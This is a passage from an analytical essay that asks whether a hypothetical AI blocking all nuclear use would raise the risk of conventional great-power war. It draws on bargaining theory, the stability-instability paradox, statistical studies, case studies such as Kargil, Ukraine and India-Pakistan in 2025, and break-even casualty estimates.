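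The block would also change nothing if the war were not worth fighting on conventional grounds. If the territory is worth only 50, the expected result is 35 − 40 = −5, and the government does not attack, with or without a nuclear risk. Jervis thinks nuclear weapons have helped to keep the peace, but he accepts that modernisation has made the likely gains from war fairly low. If those gains are low enough almost everywhere, premise 3 fails.

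Nuclear risk restrains the victim of a minor provocation. Suppose a weak state gains 10 from a cross-border raid. If the victim responded by invading, the raider would lose 60 and the victim would gain 15, mainly because the invasion would stop future raids. But a 3 per cent chance of a nuclear loss of 1,000 subtracts 30 from the victim's gain, so the victim does not invade and the raider keeps its 10. If the AI blocks nuclear use, invading is worthwhile, and a raid that led to an invasion would leave the raider 50 worse off. The raider should stop raiding if it expects the victim to invade.

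Schram's model includes both sides' decisions about a larger war. A defender chooses how strong an army to keep, a challenger decides whether to try to take some territory, and the defender then decides whether to fight for it. If they fight, the war may turn nuclear by accident. Schram calls the rate of such accidents n. He uses n = 0 for the world before nuclear weapons, but n = 0 describes a complete block on nuclear use equally well. He finds that wars are more common when n is zero. When n is higher, some of the peace comes from defenders who give up the territory because they are afraid to fight for it.

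If both sides have the same stakes and costs, Schram's formulas depend on a single ratio:

k = αv / (c + nN)

The value of the territory is v, the loss from conventional fighting is c per unit of time, the loss from a nuclear war is N, and α is how quickly conventional fighting tends to settle the dispute. The challenger avoids a war if the defender's chance of winning is at least k, and the defender is willing to fight if that chance is at least 1 − k.

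Suppose αv is 6, c is 10 and nN is 5, so that k is 40 per cent. A defender with an even chance of winning will not fight, because it would need at least a 60 per cent chance. The challenger does not want a war either, but it knows the defender will give in, so it takes the territory. The block makes nN zero and raises k to 60 per cent. Both sides are now willing to fight, so they go to war over territory that the challenger would otherwise have taken without bloodshed.

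A block would also change the size of the army a defender needs. Schram suggests that nuclear risk reduced the army needed to defend territory both sides valued highly, such as West Germany during the Cold War. It increased the army needed for territory that neither valued much, because the defender wanted better odds before it would risk fighting. A block might therefore make minor allies easier to defend and important ones harder. Schram's model does not cover wars for national survival, in which a government might launch nuclear weapons deliberately, and it assumes that only the defender can build up its army.

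### Why cheaper war need not mean more war

The attacker with an expected gain of 30 could only fight or stay at home. In reality, the defender could also offer it something. In 1995 Fearon used this possibility to question most explanations of war. Since fighting destroys lives and property, there should always be some agreement that leaves both sides better off than a war would, and the puzzle is why they fail to reach it.

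Suppose the defender holds the whole territory, also values it at 100, and would suffer the same conventional and nuclear losses as the attacker.

| | With a 5% nuclear risk | Under the block |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's expected result from war | −20 | 30 |
| Defender's expected result from war | −60 | −10 |
| Attacker's share in deals that both prefer to war | 0 to 100 | 30 to 100 |

When war carries a nuclear risk, both sides prefer any division of the territory to war, including the current one, in which the attacker gets nothing. When the AI blocks nuclear use, the attacker would rather fight than accept less than 30, but the defender would rather give up 30 than fight. The block narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, but some such deal exists as long as war does any damage.

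A block might therefore lead first to demands rather than invasions. The conventionally stronger side would ask for territory, a friendlier government next door or better terms of trade, and the weaker side would probably give up something. A surrender without fighting would not increase C*, the number of deaths per year from conventional war with the AI in place, but the people who came under foreign rule might still consider it a serious harm.

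Fearon gave two main reasons why states fail to reach a deal. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and determination, and has reasons to bluff. The second is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once its position has improved. He also considered prizes that cannot be divided, but gave them less weight. Both of the main problems exist without a block, but a block could make them more likely to lead to war.

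Private information becomes more dangerous because the defender has less to fear from a failed negotiation. Suppose the defender does not know whether war would cost the attacker 40 or only 10. Under the block, an attacker with the lower cost expects 60 from war and will not accept less. The defender can guarantee peace by offering 60 and keeping 40. Or it can offer 30, which leaves it with 70 if the attacker accepts and −10 if the attacker fights. The smaller offer is better on average if the chance that the attacker has the lower cost is below 37.5 per cent.

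With the nuclear risk, the low-cost attacker expects only 10 from war, so the defender can ensure peace by offering 10. Offering nothing keeps that 10 but risks a war worth −60 to the defender, so it is better only if the chance of facing the low-cost attacker is below about 6 per cent. If that chance is 20 per cent, the defender offers 10 and ensures peace when there is a nuclear risk, but under the block it makes the smaller offer and accepts a 20 per cent chance of war.

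Kroenig and Trager mention a similar case, in which a government has publicly promised not to make a concession. The government might prefer a conventional war to breaking its promise, but make the concession if the alternative were nuclear war. Removing the nuclear danger would then lead to war instead of a deal.

States might also have more to hide. Jervis argues that without nuclear weapons, they would put great effort into finding ways to win quickly and without heavy losses, as Germany did in 1940. A government that found such a plan could not reveal it to get better terms, because the other side would prepare for it. The size of a conventional army is easier to judge than a leader's willingness to risk nuclear war, but a rival could not tell from it how well a surprise attack would work.

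A commitment problem can cause war even if both sides know everything. Suppose there is a block and the war would cost each side only 10. The attacker demands 60, which is what it expects from fighting, and the defender would keep 40. But the land demanded includes the hills that protect the rest of the country, and holding them would raise the attacker's chance of winning a second war to 95 per cent. The attacker could then demand 85 in total, leaving the defender with 15, and nobody could make it keep a promise not to. The defender expects 30 − 10 = 20 from fighting now, so it fights. Without the block, the nuclear risk would make fighting now worth −30 to the defender, and it would do better to give up the hills.

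Jervis points out that even countries content with the status quo have gone to war because each could make itself safer only by making the other less safe. He argues that nobody can see a major war as a way to become safer as long as it would devastate both sides. If an AI blocked nuclear use, a government might think a major war would make it safer.

Fearon's theory therefore implies that war would not necessarily become more common just because it became less dangerous. States might settle many disputes on terms that favour the stronger army. But war would probably still become more likely, because attackers would demand more and defenders would have less reason to give in.

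### Kapur's objection

Kapur thinks that many scholars misapply the paradox to India and Pakistan. They attribute violence between the two countries to nuclear stability, arguing that both feel safe from nuclear war and so feel free to fight. But if conventional war were unlikely to turn nuclear, Kapur argues, Pakistan's nuclear weapons would do little to deter an Indian attack. Since India has the stronger army, Pakistan would then be cautious and India would retaliate forcefully. Instead, as of 2005, Pakistan or its proxies were making limited attacks on Indian territory, and India was not retaliating in kind.

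*India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* attributes violence between the two countries to nuclear danger rather than nuclear safety. In its account, a full-scale war would carry a serious risk of nuclear escalation, which deters an all-out Indian response and so lets Pakistan make limited attacks. The danger also draws international attention to the dispute over Kashmir, which Pakistan wants. Kapur accepts that the paradox did apply to the Cold War, when nuclear stability encouraged violence between the superpowers.

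Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that some models produce Kapur's result. If the risk of nuclear war grows with the severity of the fighting, a strong country may not press its advantage, and a weak one may find starting a conflict more attractive. They expect such cases to be exceptions. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It treats "stability-instability" and "brinkmanship" as two of four models of nuclear crises and argues that different models fit different circumstances.

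If Kapur is right, a block should reduce Pakistani raids, because Pakistan would lose its protection from a full Indian response. Attacks would also no longer create a nuclear crisis that other governments would rush to resolve. The simple version of the paradox, in which more nuclear safety means more violence of every kind, does not account for this benefit.

Kapur's argument is much less reassuring about major war, since India would be freer to invade whether or not the raids stopped. India might not want to invade, because occupying a hostile country would be expensive, but it could demand a settlement in Kashmir on its own terms. Pakistan would then have to accept or fight a stronger army. Pakistan might also be unable to stop the raids completely, because it may not fully control the militants behind them. Under a block, an attack that Islamabad had not ordered could still bring an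 Indian invasion.

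## Whether nuclear weapons have prevented great-power war

In theory, nuclear danger could deter conventional war between great powers. Premise 3 is that it has. Testing that claim requires explaining why certain wars did not happen, and scholars have disagreed about the explanation for about forty years.

### The long peace

No two great powers have fought a full war against each other since Chinese and American troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, though Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other in border clashes in 1969. In *The Long Peace* (1986), the historian John Lewis Gaddis pointed out that the absence of such a war was surprising, because the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals and went through repeated crises, several of which could easily have started a war in an earlier century. Gaddis gave nuclear weapons much of the credit, because they made leaders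 think about what a war would do to their own countries. He also credited other things, including the simplicity of a world with only two superpowers and the spy satellites that let each side watch the other's forces.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave more weight to the weapons themselves. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that a leader planning a conventional war can always hope to win quickly and with few losses, since nobody knows how a campaign will go. But a leader considering an attack on a nuclear state can see that it might end in ruin, and does not need a precise calculation to be deterred. John Mearsheimer takes a similar view. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* quotes him as calling nuclear weapons "the ultimate deterrent" and saying that they make states more cautious about using any kind of military force against each other.

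The Cuban missile crisis is probably the best evidence that nuclear weapons have prevented great-power war. In October 1962 the United States had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba than the Soviet Union did, and several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles and invade. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and a bargain instead, largely because he feared an attack could lead to nuclear war.

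John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the superpowers would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. Both had come out of the Second World War with most of what they wanted, and Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over invading the West. Both also knew what a conventional world war was like. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the last one, and it had seen how many tanks and aircraft American factories could produce once mobilised for war. Mueller compared conventional and nuclear war to jumping from a fifth-floor window and from a fiftieth-floor window. The higher jump is worse, but anyone reasonably happy with life will avoid both.

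South America gives Mueller some support, since no country there has nuclear weapons and wars between its states have been rare. The 1930s are harder for him to explain, because Europeans remembered the First World War vividly and still fought another one 21 years after it ended. Mueller answers that the second war needed Hitler. He may be right, but future leaders could also be unusually reckless. Memory also fades, so even if the experience of 1945 restrained leaders during the Cold War, it may do less to restrain those born decades later.

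Gaddis, Waltz and Mueller all assume that the peace since 1945 needs an explanation. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, questioned this in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). He used the wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to build models in which wars start at a constant average rate and their death tolls vary as widely as those of real wars. These models often produced periods as peaceful as the decades after 1945, and periods as violent as the thirty years before. Clauset calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

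The risk of large wars could still have fallen a good deal after 1945 without the records proving it, because such wars are so rare. Clauset also counted wars between all kinds of states, and the peace looks less like luck if one counts only wars between great powers. By a rough count, they fought each other in seven wars between 1815 and 1945: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. That is about one every 19 years. If wars came at random at that rate, the chance of having none between the Korean armistice in 1953 and 2026 would be only 2 per cent.

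But great-power wars came in clusters long before nuclear weapons existed. There were none for almost forty years after Waterloo, and then four broke out in 17 years. The peace since 1953 has lasted nearly twice as long as the one after Waterloo, so chance does not explain it very well. Even if chance could be ruled out, Mueller's explanation could still be right.

### Counting wars between nuclear states

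Many political scientists have used larger datasets to study this question. They compare every pair of countries, year by year, to see whether pairs in which both states have nuclear weapons fight less than other pairs. Each observation is a "pair-year", such as India and Pakistan in 1999 or Tanzania and Turkey in 1999.

Rauchhaus used this method in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) and found that the odds of war fall steeply when both states have nuclear weapons and rise when only one does. He also found more risk-taking in minor disputes between nuclear states, as the stability-instability paradox predicts. According to Bell and Miller's *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), his results implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war.

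No real cause of peace is that powerful. In a post about their attempt to replicate the result, Bell and Miller (2013) blamed a computational error. The data would have caused trouble anyway, as one can see from the counts that Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, took from Rauchhaus's dataset:

| | Pair-years with a war | Pair-years without |
|---|---|---|
| Both states nuclear | 0 | 805 |
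| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 |

Because no nuclear pair in the data fought a war, an ordinary regression can't give a finite estimate of how much less likely war is between nuclear states. One standard correction adds half an observation to each of the four cells (nuclear or not, war or no war). Beiser-McGrath shows that this reverses the result, because nuclear pairs now have half a war in 806 pair-years, more than four times the rate of other pairs. If a researcher instead counted the 1999 fighting at Kargil as a war in one of the original 805 pair-years, the rate for nuclear pairs would be about nine times that of the others.

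The absence of wars between nuclear-armed pairs is also weaker evidence than it looks. At the rate of the other pairs, one would expect only about 0.11 wars in 805 pair-years, and there would be a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. But most of the other pairs are countries like Tanzania and Turkey, which have little reason to fight each other. If nuclear pairs would be 25 times as likely to fight as the average pair if they had no nuclear weapons, one would expect 2.7 wars, and the chance of seeing none would be about 6 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on how likely these countries would have been to fight without their weapons, which is what the researchers are trying to find out.

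Bell and Miller used data from 1945 to 2000 and more suitable methods, and found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war with each other than other pairs of states. Besides the error, they give several reasons for the difference, including that a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive even without nuclear weapons and that most nuclear states are far apart. The apparent increase in minor conflict between nuclear states also disappeared once they accounted for how much each pair had fought before both had nuclear weapons.

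With so few cases, Bell and Miller's finding of "not significantly less likely" is compatible with nuclear weapons having no effect or a large one. They also acknowledge that nuclear weapons may still deter certain kinds of war, such as wars of conquest. A country like Pakistan worries most about those wars, and an invader might become much more willing to start one under a complete block.

Other studies find some restraint. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred, but that opponents of nuclear states were less inclined to use violence. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalyses Bell and Miller's data and criticises their pooling of very different pairs of countries. When those differences are handled in other ways, nuclear states are less likely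 to be the targets of military disputes. Bell and Miller's finding of more minor conflict when only one state in a pair was nuclear proved less robust.

### Disputes short of war

Because wars between nuclear states are rare, some researchers study smaller disputes. Kroenig and Trager tested the paradox on 624 pair-years between 1950 and 1992 in which both states had nuclear weapons. They called a pair stable if each state could deliver a nuclear weapon to the other's homeland. By this standard, the United States and China were an unstable pair until 1981, when China became able to reach the American homeland. Disputes occurred in 10 per cent of the stable pair-years and 4 per cent of the unstable ones.

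After controlling for trade, distance, military strength and democracy, Kroenig and Trager report that stability raises the probability of a dispute by 952 per cent, from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent a year. The estimate is imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that run from practically zero to 0.4 per cent for unstable pairs and from practically zero to 3.4 per cent for stable ones. The whole sample contains only 46 disputes, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

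Kroenig and Trager also considered whether states that expected trouble had built better nuclear forces, which would make stability look like the cause of disputes. When they tried to control for each pair's likelihood of becoming stable, the effect fell to about 400 per cent. They still found an effect after leaving out the main nuclear rivals (the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan). These checks help, but a more convincing test would have required a cause of nuclear stability that was unrelated to conflict, and they could not find one.

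Applying their result to a blocking AI would take a long extrapolation, because in every stable pair they studied, each country could still hit the other with nuclear weapons. A complete block would remove the first-strike danger that they think restrains unstable pairs, but it would also remove the danger of retaliation that all the stable pairs faced.

Early and Asal (2018), in *Nuclear weapons, existential threats, and the stability-instability paradox*, measured that danger more directly, using an index of how far each nuclear state could threaten another's existence. They applied it to pairs of nuclear states from 1950 to 2001. A state that could threaten its rival with annihilation was more willing to start using force, but was no safer from attack. If this also holds for major war, it counts against premise 3, since the most threatening arsenals should deter best. Most uses of force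 in such data are small, though, and a government may risk a border clash with a country it would not dare to invade.

Nuclear states might also fight each other through third parties. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) attribute some of the field's mixed results to datasets that leave out indirect conflict. After adding a measure of it, they found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. This could be because nuclear danger pushed rivals away from direct war, or because most nuclear states are powerful enough to support clients all over the world.

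### Building a rival without nuclear weapons

A better comparison for India and Pakistan would be the same two countries without nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, tried to construct one with a method called synthetic control. They combined other pairs of countries with a similar history of conflict into a weighted average that closely tracked the real pair's conflict level before both states had nuclear weapons. They then used that average to estimate what would have happened if the real pair had not both acquired nuclear weapons. They had enough data, from 1954 to 2010, to do this for three nuclear-armed pairs.

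| Pair | Both nuclear from | Largest parts of the mixture | Later conflict compared with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel (57%), Greece–Turkey (32%) | Much higher |
| China and India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica (53%), Greece–Turkey (35%) | About the same |
| North Korea and the United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia (35%), Greece–Turkey (29%) | Lower |

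Only India and Pakistan fit the simple version of the paradox. Bailo and Goldsmith are wary even of that case, because its apparent fit is the reason scholars have paid it so much attention. The mixture is also questionable, because more than half of the imaginary non-nuclear India and Pakistan consists of Egypt and Israel, which had been at peace since their 1979 treaty. The North Korean result rests on only four years of data after 2006.

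Bailo and Goldsmith's measure of conflict also makes their study a poor test of premise 3. Their scale puts every war with at least 1,000 deaths in the same top category for deaths. The 1971 war, in which India defeated Pakistan and helped Bangladesh become independent, therefore counts for no more than Kargil. Kargil even scores higher, because the study averages scores over five years and more small clashes preceded it. India and Pakistan clashed more often after 1990, but their wars became smaller. With a scale that gave more weight to large wars, Bailo and Goldsmith might have found that nuclear weapons had made the rivalry less deadly.

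### Few nuclear pairs, and unusual ones

All these studies are short of evidence. Bailo and Goldsmith's data include 44 pairs of nuclear states, 25 of which had no recorded conflict. Several are allies, such as Britain and France. Adding more years does not help much. Britain and France were at peace for all 51 years that the data include them as a nuclear pair, but for the same reasons each year, so those years are far from 51 independent pieces of evidence.

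Researchers can easily make a small sample look bigger than it is. Duck of Minerva's *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* criticises an earlier study in which Kroenig turned 20 nuclear crises into 52 observations, partly by counting the Cuban missile crisis once from each side. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, recalculated the uncertainty in that study and found that its main result, an advantage for the state with more nuclear weapons, was no longer statistically significant. They think nuclear crises may be too rare to draw firm conclusions from.

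Even a much larger sample would be biased, because governments do not build nuclear weapons at random. India and Pakistan had fought three wars before either had a usable arsenal, and their rivalry was one of the reasons they built the weapons. A simple comparison of states with and without nuclear weapons would make the weapons look like a cause of that rivalry. Other nuclear states are rich, distant from each other or allied, so the same comparison would make their weapons look like the cause of a peace they would have had anyway. These errors go in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

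Controlling for past conflict helps with the first error, but governments also arm against threats they expect in the future, and no dataset records those well. The effect of nuclear weapons is also hard to isolate because they first appeared in 1945, along with the United Nations and a lasting American military presence in Europe, and there is no comparison case with those other changes but without the bomb.

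### Kargil, 1999

Individual cases can provide evidence that statistics lack, because leaders sometimes explain why they held back. By May 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani infiltrators had occupied high positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. In the first week of that month, they captured five soldiers from an Indian patrol and later tortured them to death, according to Bharati (2021). India fought uphill to recover the positions, and the fighting lasted until July.

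Whether this conflict was a war depends on the definition. The University of Alabama's *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets* notes that one major dataset counts it as a war only because many small engagements add up to around 1,000 deaths. Either way, nuclear weapons did not stop Pakistan from crossing the Line of Control.

Nuclear weapons may have stopped India from crossing the Line of Control in 1999. When Pakistan sent infiltrators into Indian-held Kashmir in 1965, India responded by invading Pakistan itself, towards Lahore. In 1999 India kept its forces on its own side, even though this made its attacks much harder. The comparison favours premise 3, but two scholars of the region disagree about why India held back, as Bailo and Goldsmith recount. Paul Kapur quotes V. P. Malik, then India's army chief, as saying that political leaders wanted international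 support. Sumit Ganguly replies that a government facing an angry public and an election would not have held back for that reason alone, and concludes that it feared nuclear escalation.

Ganguly admits that he is inferring this motive and has no conclusive public statement to support it. Malik's explanation is direct testimony, but a general might prefer to describe his government as statesmanlike rather than afraid. The two motives could also have worked together, since foreign governments were so concerned about Kargil partly because both countries had nuclear weapons. The 1965 comparison makes it reasonable to think that nuclear danger helped keep the war small, but it does not show that India would have invaded without that danger.

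### Russia's war on Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 bears on premise 3 because it did not lead to a war between Russia and NATO. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the invasion itself did not start a war between nuclear states. Through the first four years of the fighting, NATO countries gave Ukraine weapons, money and intelligence but did not send their own forces into battle.

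*Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling* (Park, 2026) argues that Russia used its nuclear arsenal as a shield and could invade because it was confident that the West would not intervene directly. Park calls the result a "strategic ceiling", under which a brutal conventional war can continue without spreading to the nuclear powers behind each side. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, stresses that Russia is restrained too, and argues that Moscow does only what it believes will not threaten its existence.

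There is good evidence that nuclear danger affected Western decisions. President Biden said in March 2022 that direct fighting between NATO and Russia would be the Third World War and had to be avoided. But Western governments might have stayed out even if Russia had no nuclear weapons, because NATO had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine and a conventional war with Russia would still have been terrible. They would probably have found it harder, though, to explain why they were letting an army much weaker than their own attack its neighbour.

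Russia's nuclear arsenal, the world's largest, did not deter every attack on its territory. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 its drones hit long-range bombers at bases deep inside Russia. Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon. Its nuclear threats may have seemed believable only for losses much greater than these.

The paradox does not clearly predict what should have happened next. E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox*, written early in the war, describes how Andrew Kydd used it to argue that the conflict would probably stay limited, while Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson used it to warn of a wider conventional war. If the paradox supports both predictions, neither outcome is much of a test of it. The article also suggests that Russia was cautious towards NATO simply because its conventional forces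 were weaker.

If a complete block on nuclear use had existed in 2022, NATO could have intervened in Ukraine without risking nuclear retaliation. Russia might have foreseen this and decided not to invade. Or it might have invaded anyway, expecting NATO to stay out for other reasons, and faced a conventional war with the whole alliance if it was wrong. Nuclear weapons may therefore have made a regional war more likely and a great-power war less likely.

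### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting of May 2025 tested Pakistan's nuclear threat more severely than Kargil had. In April, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck targets across the border with missiles and drones, and Pakistan struck back. The fighting stopped after four days. During the Kargil war in 1999, India would not send forces across the Line of Control, but in 2025 it bombed Pakistani air bases, including some that probably have nuclear missions.

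The nuclear danger that Kapur thought was restraining India in 2005 did not prevent air and missile strikes in 2025. But the Indian army did not carry out the kind of invasion that Pakistan's short-range nuclear missiles were meant to deter. Park puts the deaths in the dozens and says Pakistan aimed at military logistics and avoided major civilian centres. He thinks both governments felt free to use force because each was sure the other would not escalate to a full-scale invasion.

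Park credits American mediation with helping end the fighting, but thinks both sides accepted it so quickly because of "nuclear anxiety", and that India might otherwise have pushed on for a decisive victory. India denies that any outside mediation took place. It had also said from the start that its strikes were limited, and it may never have wanted to occupy any of Pakistan, a country of some 250 million people.

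Park's argument is hard to test because he uses nuclear weapons to explain both why the fighting began and why it stopped. His other two cases are Ukraine and Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, and he presents all three as evidence that nuclear weapons have made conventional war easier to start. But he chose conflicts in which fighting broke out. A fair test would also include crises in which nuclear-armed governments decided not to fight, which receive much less attention.

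The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is still useful evidence because it narrows down what nuclear weapons might be preventing between them. They do not prevent raids, air strikes or attacks on military bases. They could still be preventing a ground invasion, but so could the difficulty of occupying a hostile country.

### Taking weapons away from states that have long had them

Almost all of this evidence concerns states that acquired nuclear weapons or already had them. A complete block would simultaneously prevent nine states from using their weapons, and no study has observed anything like that. South Africa disabled its small arsenal in 1990, but it had no nuclear-armed rival nearby. Ukraine handed the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s, and Russia later attacked it, which many people regard as a warning against disarmament. However, Ukraine never had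 full control of those warheads, and Russia kept its own, whereas a neutral AI would have blocked Russia's weapons too.

Losing nuclear weapons would not necessarily reverse the effects of gaining them. Eighty years without a nuclear war have given governments time to settle borders, build alliances and get used to peace, and some of that could last without the threat that may have helped create it. But some countries have kept smaller armies because they or their allies had nuclear weapons. If an AI blocked nuclear use, these countries would be more exposed than if the bomb had never been invented.

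The cases suggest that blocking nuclear use would raise the risk of invasion more than it would raise the number of border clashes and air strikes, which nuclear weapons have failed to prevent. This inference is tentative because it rests on a few crises in which leaders had other reasons to hold back. Still, it fits Kargil, Ukraine and the India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025 better than the view that nuclear weapons prevent all fighting or the view that they make no difference.

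It is much harder to say how large the effect would be. In the invented example with the five premises, the yearly chance of great-power war was 0.2 per cent with nuclear weapons and 1 per cent under the AI. The chance of 73 years without such a war would be 86 per cent at a constant yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, and 48 per cent at 1 per cent. The peace since Korea therefore does not even show which rate is closer to the risk today, with nuclear weapons in place.

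The risk without nuclear weapons is even more uncertain. If Mueller is right, it is about the same as the risk today. If nuclear weapons are the only reason that great-power war has become rarer since 1945, it could be as high as it was between 1815 and 1945, about 5 per cent a year. In the invented example, the AI does more harm than good if the risk under the block exceeds 1.2 per cent. The historical record is not enough to tell whether the real risk would be above or below that.

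## Whether the block would save more lives than it costs

Premise 5 is that the added conventional war would do more harm than the nuclear war the AI prevents. If nothing replaces nuclear deterrence, as premise 4 assumes, whether premise 5 is true depends on how likely each kind of war is and how many people it would kill. Strategists have already analysed two hypothetical worlds that resemble one with a complete block, one in which every state has given up its nuclear weapons and another in which missile defences stop nearly all of them.

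### A world that has disarmed

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, complained that advocates of disarmament rarely asked whether the world they wanted would be safer than one with a few nuclear weapons. He pointed out that nobody had nuclear weapons in 1939, but the United States invented and used them before World War II ended. Countries that disarmed would still know how to build them, so it would be useful to know how many weapons any government could make and how soon. The United States took about five years to make its first two, but Schelling thought a country that had already produced them, such as India, might need only a few weeks. Inspectors could not rule out cheating, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator.

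If war seemed likely, each government would expect its rivals to start rebuilding and would hurry to finish first. The winner could bomb the other side's laboratories or demand its surrender. Schelling therefore expected the former nuclear powers to keep rebuilding plans ready to start immediately, with each other's facilities already chosen as targets. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. He did see some hope that rivals might agree to rebuild small arsenals together under inspection.

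Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling overrated what a handful of bombs could do. Following the writer Ward Wilson, Bollfrass argued that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that destroying cities does not win wars. In the American Civil War, Union forces burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the Confederacy lost only when Union forces had surrounded its armies. Japan is the obvious counterexample because it surrendered within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, although Wilson disputes that the bombs were the reason. Bollfrass also argued that the great powers would never have disarmed without first improving their relations and agreeing on how to punish cheating, so they would be slower to panic than Schelling supposed.

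Most of Schelling's dangers would disappear under a lasting block. A government would gain nothing by building a weapon it could not use, so it would have no reason to race, and its rivals would have no reason to bomb its laboratories. But Bollfrass's reassurance would disappear too, because states have to get along fairly well to disarm by agreement, while an AI could block the weapons of states that still hated each other. Schelling also wrote that one might hope a world without nuclear weapons would have no major wars, "but it always did," and that point does not depend on states rebuilding their weapons.

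The case is different if the block might end, because the AI would leave the warheads in place. If the block failed for every state at once, ordinary deterrence would return without a race to rebuild. But if one state got free of it first, that state would have a full arsenal, whereas the winner of the rearmament race Schelling described would have only a few hurriedly built bombs. A government losing a conventional war would have a strong reason to look for a way around the block.

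### A world with near-perfect missile defences

The political scientist Charles Glaser wrote *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* in 1984, a year after President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles. Glaser argued that the superpowers might be less safe if both had excellent defences than if neither had any. One of his reasons was that small gains in offensive forces would then matter a great deal.

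Small improvements in weapons matter little when neither side has a defence. Fetter (1994), in *Strategic Defenses*, estimated that the United States or Russia could absorb a surprise attack and still kill 60 to 100 million people in the other country. Making that retaliation a third more powerful would increase the deaths by only 5 to 12 per cent, so neither side had much reason to worry about the other building more weapons. But suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that stops 99.9 per cent of the other's, so that one gets through on average. If one side then invents a decoy that lowers the other's success rate to 99 per cent, it can expect to hit ten targets while losing one. Both sides would spend heavily to find such a decoy and would worry constantly that the other had already found one.

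Glaser's other reason was that the superpowers would fear a conventional war less if it could no longer lead to their destruction. This danger applies fully to the blocking AI. The contest over small offensive gains would arise only if states thought they could find a way past the AI. If the block is complete and permanent, the only danger left from both imaginary worlds is the loss of a restraint on conventional war.

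### The break-even calculation

The AI saves lives if

The block would save lives on balance if (fall in the yearly chance of nuclear war) × (deaths in a nuclear war) > (rise in the yearly chance of conventional great-power war) × (deaths in such a war).

This is the inequality behind premise 5 with its sides swapped. It assumes for simplicity that conventional wars become more frequent but no deadlier. Dividing the left-hand side by the deaths in a conventional war gives the most the AI could raise the chance of conventional war without causing more deaths than it prevents.

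Two illustrative cases show how widely the answer can vary. In both, a conventional great-power war kills 70 million people, near the low end of the usual estimates of the Second World War's death toll.

| | High nuclear risk | Low nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of nuclear war without the AI | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Deaths in a nuclear war | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Expected deaths prevented per year | 5 million | 100,000 |
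| Break-even rise in the yearly chance of conventional war | about 7 percentage points | about 0.14 percentage points |

With the high estimate of nuclear risk, the AI seems very unlikely to do more harm than good. If the chance of great-power war is now 0.2 per cent a year, it could rise to more than 7 per cent, or about one war every 14 years, before the AI caused more deaths than it prevented. Great powers fought each other less often than that even between 1815 and 1945. With the low estimate, the chance could rise only to 0.34 per cent, so the AI would do more harm than good if it doubled the risk of great-power war.

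Wars could also become deadlier without becoming more frequent, because the winning side would have less reason to stop early. Suppose the yearly chance of great-power war stays at 0.2 per cent but the average death toll rises from 20 million to 70 million. That would add 100,000 expected deaths a year, as many as the AI would prevent in the low-risk case.

### How likely nuclear war is

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, ran the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. They asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys. The median expert gave 5 per cent, the median superforecaster 1 per cent, and a sample of the American public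 10 per cent. Spread over about twenty years, these estimates come to roughly 0.25, 0.05 and 0.5 per cent a year.

The break-even rise depends heavily on how many people would die beyond the first 10 million, which the survey did not ask. The next table gives the rise in percentage points for several possible death tolls, again assuming that a conventional war kills 70 million.

| Deaths in the nuclear war | Superforecasters (0.05% a year) | Experts (0.25% a year) | Public (0.5% a year) |
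|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 100 million | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 billion | 0.7 | 3.6 | 7 |
| 5 billion | 3.6 | 18 | 36 |

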